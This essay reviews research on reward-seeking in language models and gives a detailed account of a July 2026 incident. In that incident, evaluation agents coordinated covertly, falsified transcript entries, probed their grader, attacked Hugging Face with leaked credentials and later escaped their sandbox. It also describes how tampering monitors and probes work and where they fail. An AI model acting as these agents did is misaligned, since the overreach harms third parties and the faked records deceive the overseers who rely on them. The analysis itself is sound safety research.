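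Models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, an early and a late version of o3 reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of their transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. So the models sometimes took such actions without writing any reasoning about the grader.

The o3 results may not generalise. They come from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the measurement assumes that the invented documents changed only the beliefs they were meant to change. The researchers compared the grader with three other authorities, but another, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, may have more influence than any of them.

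The first attempt to reproduce the finding on another family of models, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), did not find the effect. It used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training might not produce reward-seeking, or the model might not have absorbed what the documents said. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their procedure many times before it worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret. For now, the evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking is a strong result on one family of models and a negative result on another.

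### Why varied training might favour the grader

How could training make a model reward-seeking when nobody rewards it for thinking about graders? Part of the answer is that training spreads whatever accompanies success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to track this. In the simplest case, where each kind of response becomes more common in proportion to its reward,

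change in a trait's share = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

Suppose the model thinks about the grader in 10 per cent of its responses, and those responses succeed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the rest. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.009 and the average reward is 0.51, so the share of responses with this trait rises to 11.8 per cent after one round and 41 per cent after ten. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking* rewarded only the quality of an action and varied how strongly an unrewarded trait correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. It could not spread if no response had it to begin with, so it matters that language models have read about graders before this training starts.

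Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that researchers can test competing explanations against measurements.

*Physics of RL* offers one possible explanation for reward-seeking, which is that it becomes more likely to emerge as training becomes more varied. In the paper's toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it is very unlikely at the start.

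A small calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a model can succeed either through a habit that fits one environment or through a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. Each success multiplies the weight of the approach used by 1.2. A habit starts with a weight of 0.1 and the general strategy with 0.001. If all 40 rounds take place in one environment, both weights grow at the same rate and the habit stays a hundred times as strong. If the rounds are spread evenly over ten environments, each habit gets only four rounds and reaches 0.21, while the general strategy gets all 40 and reaches 1.47, about seven times the weight of any habit.

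A sceptic should question the calculation's assumption that thinking about the grader helps in every environment and carries over fully from one to the next. The o3 experiment can't show whether variety in training matters, because it followed one run and did not compare more varied training with less.

### Whether doubt was the cause

Models exploit weak checks, and at least some of them act on what they think graders want. Neither finding shows that they do so in search of certainty. In the experiment with impossible tasks, the agents had watched the tests fail, so they were not in doubt about the result. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions with feedback, the average cheating rate on the conflicting repair tasks rose from 33 to 38 per cent. But the agents learned from the feedback that they had failed, which left them little to be uncertain about, and the extra submissions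 also gave them more chances to find a trick that worked. A test for a search for certainty would have to start with a program that already passes and see whether the agent still alters the tests to make the pass more secure.

Højmark and colleagues varied what a model believed the grader rewards, but not how sure it was of passing. Reward-seeking also differs from tampering, because a model that switches to single quotes to please its grader changes its work without altering the measurement. The o3 results do support a premise of the second step, from certainty about the outcome to certainty about the reading. The premise is that the agent values the reading, and the late version of o3 behaved as if it did.

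One episode comes closer to a concern with certainty. Højmark and colleagues, citing an Anthropic report, describe a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model gave up part of its score to make the rest safer. But its worry about checks arose after it had the answers, so that worry can't explain why it took them. In the incident of July 2026, the agents' uncertainty about scoring may have come first.

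### Can a supervisor recognise a faked pass?

If a model fakes a pass well, the reading looks the same as an honest one, so a supervisor needs other evidence, such as a second model's review of the agent's work. Zhong and colleagues found that such monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheating on the short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on the larger repair tasks.

In 2023, Roger and colleagues proposed looking inside the model instead. To predict what the sensors will show, including when someone has tampered with them, an AI system may have to determine whether the diamond is still there. If so, a supervisor might be able to read that information from the model's internals, even without knowing whether the diamond was there in any example where tampering was possible.

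Their benchmark gives the supervisor two sets of examples. The *trusted set* contains situations simple enough that people can rule out tampering, so its measurements are always right. In the *untrusted set*, some measurements may be wrong, and the supervisor isn't told which. A developer might be in this position after training a model to imitate people, whose actions are understandable, and then training it by reinforcement, after which its actions may no longer be understandable. In the diamond dataset, a tenth of the untrusted training examples are fake positives and four tenths are real ones, so one in five examples that pass every measurement is a false pass.

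The score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For comparison, the researchers trained some detectors on the true labels, which a real supervisor would not have.

| Dataset | What the model reads | Measurements | What worked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A program that changes what is in the vault | Shine, hardness and printed name | Four methods beat the simple ones |
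| Generated stories | An AI system's plan to reach a profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | Probing for evidence of tampering, though far from perfect |
| Text properties | A text, with rules for revising it | Whether the revised text contains happy emotions, predictions and references to films | Probing for evidence of tampering, though below the detector with true labels |
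| Function correctness | A function and its tests | The result of each test | The simple methods, with low scores for every method |

The two simple methods train a model to predict the measurements, either on the trusted set alone or on all the examples, and use its confidence as the score. Most of the others use a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as its input. In *probing for evidence of tampering*, the researchers first train a model to predict all the measurements. They then train a probe to distinguish the trusted examples from untrusted ones in which the measurements disagree, since something must have gone wrong in those. Finally, they apply the probe to examples in which every measurement passes. They hope that successful tampering produces internal activity similar to that of tampering that partly failed.

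Another probe learns to separate trusted passes from untrusted ones, assuming that faked passes are stranger than real ones. A third, *probing after concept erasure*, removes information about whether all the measurements passed and then learns what else distinguishes good examples. *Exclusion fine-tuning* leaves out part of the untrusted set when training the combined prediction, so that this prediction will depend on the diamond and not on signs of tampering. It helped on the diamond dataset but on none of the others.

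Even the good results call for caution. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about the best diamond scores, describing them in one place as close to those of a detector with true labels and in another as well short of them. In the stories, GPT-4 wrote the plans, predicted what the auditor would find and supplied the "true" labels, so a single mistake by GPT-4 could affect all three. In the function dataset, a fake positive is a wrong program that passes weak tests by luck. No tampering is involved, which may be why the methods for finding tampering did so poorly there.

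A good score would also not be enough for everyday use. A detector might catch 90 per cent of faked passes and wrongly flag 5 per cent of real ones. In the diamond data, where one pass in five is fake, discarding the passes it flagged would cut the share of fakes to under 3 per cent. But if only one pass in 1,000 were fake, more than 98 per cent of the passes it flagged would be real.

### Two reasons for sensors to agree

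These methods try to distinguish between the reasons instruments might agree. In the factory, the camera and the scale normally agree because the clips are in the bins. If the agent tapes up a photograph and puts a stone on the scale, they still agree, but only because the agent chose a stone of the right weight to match the picture. A model might predict both readings in the first case by working out that the bins are full, and in the second by working out how the photograph and the stone will affect the instruments. A supervisor who could see which calculation the model had used would know whether to believe the readings.

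Failed tampering should also leave traces. If the agent covers the camera but forgets the scale, the two readings conflict, whereas a shortfall of clips without tampering lowers both. Detecting a conflict requires a measurement with several parts, because a single yes or no leaves nothing to compare. A long video from one camera could be enough, since a forged recording may contain mistakes.

Roger and colleagues call these arguments speculative and point out a gap in the second. Suppose a thief tries to cover the camera and the factory's agent stops the thief. A model predicting the readings would also represent this tampering attempt, which might have left traces, even though the final readings are honest. A detector of this kind could therefore penalise an agent for protecting its instruments.

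Even if faked and honest readings have different causes, there is no guarantee that anyone can find the difference. Fermat's test for prime numbers checks whether *aⁿ* − *a* is divisible by *n*. Every prime passes for every value of *a*, but so does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, because of a coincidence among its factors. A system that had learned only Fermat's test would treat 561 the same way as a prime. The Rabin–Miller test can distinguish them, but it uses a step that Fermat's test lacks. Similarly, a model might predict both faked and honest readings well without computing anything that distinguishes them.

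Evidence from newer models is somewhat encouraging because it shows that people can find information about graders and loopholes inside them. Højmark and colleagues review reports from Anthropic in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 represented environments that were easy to exploit differently from those that were not, and when researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. Detecting this information is still a different task from deciding whether a particular pass is real.

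### Training against the detector

*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a follow-up post from Redwood, compares the problem with the wider one of training a strong model under a weaker supervisor, and argues that tampering should be easier to deal with because it has the structure just described. The main dispute in the comments concerns Roger and colleagues' use of fixed examples, with no AI system trying to get past their detectors. One commenter objected that if developers penalise whatever the detector finds, they train the model to avoid detection as well as tampering, and that a clever enough model will end up avoiding detection. Something like this happened in the apple world, where an agent trained against a tampering detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time.

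The reply in the thread was that a detector based on the model's internals might keep up as the model improves, if the model itself represents tampering as something distinct. Whether it does may depend on the kind of tampering. Rewriting the reward program is very different from doing the job, but flattering the person who rates the work differs only by degree from writing what that person wants to read, so there may be no clear line for the model to represent. A related weakness, according to the post, is that nobody has yet defined measurement tampering precisely enough to determine whether a given dataset has the right structure.

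Another commenter asked why one wouldn't just ask the model whether it had improved the work or misled its supervisor, since a capable language model should be able to tell. The reply was that this might work even for quite powerful models. The harder case would be a system trained to design useful proteins, for example, whose designs no person understands. The supervisor would have good measurements and the model's assurance, but no independent way to check either.

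## A case from July 2026: agents unsure how they would be scored

Højmark and colleagues changed what o3 believed about its grader by training the model on invented documents. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI formed a false belief about a grader on their own and acted on it for days. They were working on *ExploitGym*, a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

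The most detailed account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees wrote with a researcher from Redwood after six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

### The answer that would have passed

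In an ExploitGym task, an agent attacks a program to retrieve a *flag*, a string of characters that serves as proof of success. The instructions allow it to use only one specified vulnerability and warn that it will fail if it gets the flag any other way. The outcome is therefore a working attack through that vulnerability, and the reading is the grader's verdict.

The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs are impossible to attack in the permitted way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, before the incident, none of the company's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent). Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's grader accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it, so a model could get credit for a task that was impossible to solve in the permitted way.

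Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with enough budget to run for days. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they shared a server that supplied software packages. On the evening of July 8, an agent that took the name PHASEONE10841 from its task used this server to leave a message asking for ideas. It had worked out that its task was impossible because the program discarded the faulty code's output. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

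Within an hour, one agent had suggested a way to work out the flag for any task from public information about the benchmark. Another later confirmed that the method gave the real flag for its own task. From then on, any agent that used the method could have earned full marks by submitting the result.

The agents didn't believe this. They had read the ExploitGym paper, and some had read its published code, which checks both that the flag is correct and that the agent used the intended vulnerability to get it. They concluded that a language model would read their transcripts, find where the flag first appeared, and reject any agent that had not captured it properly. This was a reasonable inference, but OpenAI had written its own version of the grader without the second check.

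Agents that had seen the flag called themselves "poisoned". They thought that even if they later staged a convincing attack, the grader would notice that the flag had appeared earlier and fail them.

By this stage, most of these agents thought their tasks were impossible and so had given up on the outcome. They were unsure only about the reading. The incident therefore bears only on the second step of the claim, from certainty about the outcome to certainty about the reading.

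### Studying a grader that did not exist

An agent could not submit the flag just to see what happened, because submitting ended its run. Some invented figures illustrate why it might then study how the grader worked without first testing whether the grader read transcripts.

Suppose an agent has the flag and is 90 per cent sure that the grader will read its transcript. If it submits the flag, it expects to pass 10 per cent of the time. It could instead fake a legitimate capture. The fake would fool a transcript-reading grader 30 per cent of the time, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the attempt crashes the run. The agent's chance of passing is then

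0.8 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 29.6%

If it could first find out whether the grader reads transcripts, it would fake the capture only when it had to:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 31.6%

So learning the truth about the grader would raise this agent's estimated chance of passing by two percentage points. If it instead learned how to fool such a grader 60 per cent of the time, its estimated chance would rise to 51.2 per cent, a gain of almost 22 points. The agent therefore expects to gain more by studying the grader it imagines than by checking whether that grader exists. A confident false belief can survive in this way because testing it looks like a poor use of effort.

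A gain of two points is small for one agent but adds up across a group. If one agent gave up its own chance of passing to find out, and 700 others each gained two points, those 700 could expect 14 more passes in total. The agents reasoned along similar lines. Several that were about to submit set up automatic alerts to tell the others when the grader ran and what it did. The alerts could not help the agents that set them, whose runs would be over by then, and a malfunction could spoil those agents' own grading.

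The first attempts, on July 9, produced false alarms when agents triggered their own alerts. A few later attempts showed that the grader had read the flag, but revealed little else. On July 11, one agent, with help from several others, got an alert that revealed the beginning of the command that started the grader.

Agents lost more in other experiments. One agent tried to force its own computing environment to restart, to see whether this would help the others cheat. It never reported back, and its transcript ends right after the attempt. Another was reluctant to end its run early because it had a very large budget left, but the others urged it to go ahead. It thought it was poisoned and reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." That belief was false, and the agent could have submitted the flag and passed.

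The agent that had first proposed the alerts, known as 49903, did stop. As its submission approached, it considered a riskier trick that would not depend on the flag. It thought its flag was more than 90 per cent likely to be correct. It estimated that the trick would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and might spoil the grading in more than 20 per cent. If the grader checked only the flag, and the flag had a 95 per cent chance of being right, the agent would have risked about 19 percentage points of its chance of passing to gain at most 5. It also expected a strict grader to reject the trick. It gave up the plan and deleted its own alert minutes before submitting.

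An agent that values a check only for how much it raises its chance of success should behave this way. The example comes from one agent's written reasoning, so it can't show how the others decided when to stop, but it is evidence against the idea that these agents wanted certainty whatever it took.

### Three plans for a false pass

A second agent with PHASEONE10841's task arrived about ten hours after the board began, with a much larger budget. It took over its predecessor's notes and started assigning work to others. METR groups the plans it considered under three headings:

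| Plan | Could it make a capture look legitimate? | Could it hide an earlier sight of the flag? | Progress by July 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the target with a version that agents could attack in the permitted way | Yes | No | Agents built such versions but never got the evaluation to use them |
| Falsify the transcript | Yes | Only by changing entries already recorded | Agents falsified some new entries, but METR found no altered old ones |
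| Interfere with the grading | Yes | Yes | Agents learned part of how the grader started |

The agents made the most progress on falsifying transcripts. At least 20 per cent of the agents METR studied expressed a clear interest in doing this, and looser criteria gave estimates of around 50 per cent. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contain a false record of a command's output. All the cases METR found were small tests, such as making a harmless command appear to return a different word. METR expects it missed some cases, and it found no agent that used this method to stage a complete false capture.

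The agents' written reasoning about these plans concerned the automatic grader, not people. They apparently did not try to disguise this reasoning, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read it. METR guesses that OpenAI's policy of avoiding training on this reasoning had left the agents unconcerned about graders seeing it.

A false entry could not have changed the score, because the real grader never looked at the transcript. But people use transcripts to find out what agents have done, and the false entries were in the transcripts that METR received. In its technical report, OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR read.

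### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents hoped that records of earlier ExploitGym runs would contain clues about the grader. On July 9, PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face with transcripts from a similar benchmark and asked whether anyone had access. The next day another agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shared them.

On July 11 the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private files, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. That afternoon one of them began running its own commands on the company's servers. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during this period took part. OpenAI says agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

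METR had a language model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or shared computing resources | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
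| Restarting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model judged that about 60 of the agents mainly wanted to understand the grader, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or earlier attempts. METR did not check these labels in detail, and the two motives overlap, because an agent might read an old transcript to see either how someone solved a task or how the grader responded. The ranking is still plausible, because many of the agents already had the flag and were confident that no legitimate solution existed, so an answer key would have helped them little.

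Many agents understood that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few held back. One agent declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner for access, and accepted a veto from an agent that objected to deceiving a real person. METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting people, and none in which an agent tried to.

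The attack produced no useful information about the grader, and interest in it fell. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. METR did not look closely at the agents' final submissions, so it isn't known how many submitted the flag and passed.

### How far to trust the account

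OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and had the investigators answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The period began on June 26, but virtually all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine a narrower period, July 7 to 13.

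OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. It limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR states that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction.

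Some readers objected that an investigation on these terms is not really independent, because METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The terms are a good reason to be cautious about what the report leaves out, but less reason to doubt the central finding about the grader, because that finding embarrasses OpenAI and OpenAI's own account confirms it.

The bigger weakness is how METR analysed the material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The same model powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. The analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data for one figure and invented differences between two datasets, among other errors, and the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading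 about. One described an agent's malicious change to a Hugging Face project without making clear that the change was deceptive. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators.

The evidence became more complete over three visits. On the second visit, METR had access to about 285 transcripts, which contained only about 30 per cent of the activity it was trying to trace. For the third, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR then picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 of them to the exact action that produced them. Its counts of agents and messages are therefore better supported than its descriptions of why the agents acted.

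### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's first detailed account focused more on the agents' search for answers than on the grader. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company said in early August that the agents had targeted outside systems that they believed might contain answers to their tasks. The technical report of August 26 still describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

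OpenAI's blog post from the same day repeats this but adds that most of the agents already had the correct flag. It says that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days because of what they believed about the grader, and calls this a "failed metagame" because it didn't improve their scores. The second explanation fits METR's evidence better. The search for answers can explain why agents first looked beyond their tasks, but not why they continued once they had the answer.

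OpenAI thinks training also contributed to the agents' behaviour. It had trained the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. When it reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to this model, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had become more common, and so had attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems. Some of these attempts had earned reward. In one case, an agent that had to copy the behaviour of a hidden software library broke into the place where the library was stored and submitted the original.

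Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signs that OpenAI missed. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board. A security alert on June 27 led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decided it could continue. On July 4, agents overloaded the package server. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the board, and resumed the evaluations on July 7 without recognising how much the agents had been communicating.

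The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had not been reflective enough. He complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and none of OpenAI employees' reasoning. The blog post quotes some of the models' reasoning but leaves the decisions of the people involved largely unexplained.

### The events of July 19

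The incident continued after Hugging Face shut the agents out. On July 19, agents in one evaluation gained control of a machine outside their sandbox, the isolated environment where they were meant to work, and moved into connected OpenAI systems. In a separate run, agents built on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the package server. They used it to regain administrator rights and then took control of a research computing cluster. An alert that day led OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym runs, and on July 20 OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

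OpenAI says that these actions played no part in the Hugging Face attack. They also fell outside the dates that METR could investigate, so there is no outside analysis of the agents' reasoning to show whether they too were looking for clues about a grader. The second run does show that one group of agents' work can make things easier for another group, even when the first has stopped and the second uses a different model.

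### Doubt and its rivals

Doubt about the grader is only one of several possible causes, and the unsolved tasks clearly mattered too. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 198 that no model had solved, which made an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. This fits the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, in which agents often cheated when no honest solution could pass. But most agents with unsolved tasks never joined the board. If 20,000 agents were spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved one, while only about 1,200 agents joined the board.

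Persistence helps explain the difference. Agents that used more reasoning were more likely to join, but they also had more time to find the board, so this doesn't show that persistence made them more willing to cheat. Training for persistence can explain why an agent keeps working, but not what it works on. An equally persistent agent that cared only about the permitted attack would have kept looking for one, or reported that there was none.

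The agents' loyalty to one another is the best explanation for the sacrifices. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and METR saw no sign that they tried to benefit from others' work without contributing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, compares them to agents following functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were also choosing for every copy that reasons the same way. Since about 95 per cent of them were instances of one model, a willingness to volunteer could have benefited them all. Training to collaborate might have produced the same behaviour without that reasoning. Either way, the agents were still trying to get one another a pass, and their loyalty made the search for a false one larger.

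Events before July are a stronger objection to the idea that doubt caused the incident. The first known message on an earlier board, on May 12, came from an agent that needed a missing file. Other agents in training broke rules because a tool or website was unavailable. None of these cases seems to have involved uncertainty about a grader. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies AI agents, as saying that cheating on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity is more worrying because it suggests a deeper cause. The agents had apparently learned to break out of their environments and contact one another before they had any reason to worry about this grader. Their doubt does explain why agents that already had the answer kept going, and why they directed so much of their effort at the grader.

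Even that doesn't require a desire for certainty. An agent that wants the highest chance of passing, and thinks the flag alone has a 10 per cent chance, has plenty of reason to look for something better. The incident would be better evidence for a search for certainty if the agents had thought the flag was 95 per cent likely to pass and had attacked Hugging Face to remove the last 5 per cent of doubt. The one agent known to have reasoned about a doubt that small, 49903, decided it wasn't worth the risk.

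Telling the agents how the grader worked would probably have removed most of their reason to attack Hugging Face, but it would not have made them honest. They could have submitted the flag at once, and OpenAI would have recorded false passes on impossible tasks. OpenAI plans to address this by rewarding agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. There is some reason to expect this to work, because in experiments by Zhong and colleagues, two OpenAI models cheated much less when they had a way to ask for human help.

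OpenAI also ran a new evaluation based on ExploitGym, in which models were over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when they ran with the system prompt and surrounding software that customers use. This suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting, but the test didn't isolate the effect of uncertainty about the grader.

Doing that would require running the same tasks with three groups of agents. The first would know that the grader checks only the flag, the second would know that it also reads transcripts, and the third would know nothing about it. If doubt was the cause, the third group should investigate the grader more than either of the others. If the belief that the flag would fail was enough, the second group should investigate it as much as the third. METR could not have run this test on the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked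 access to it after the incident.
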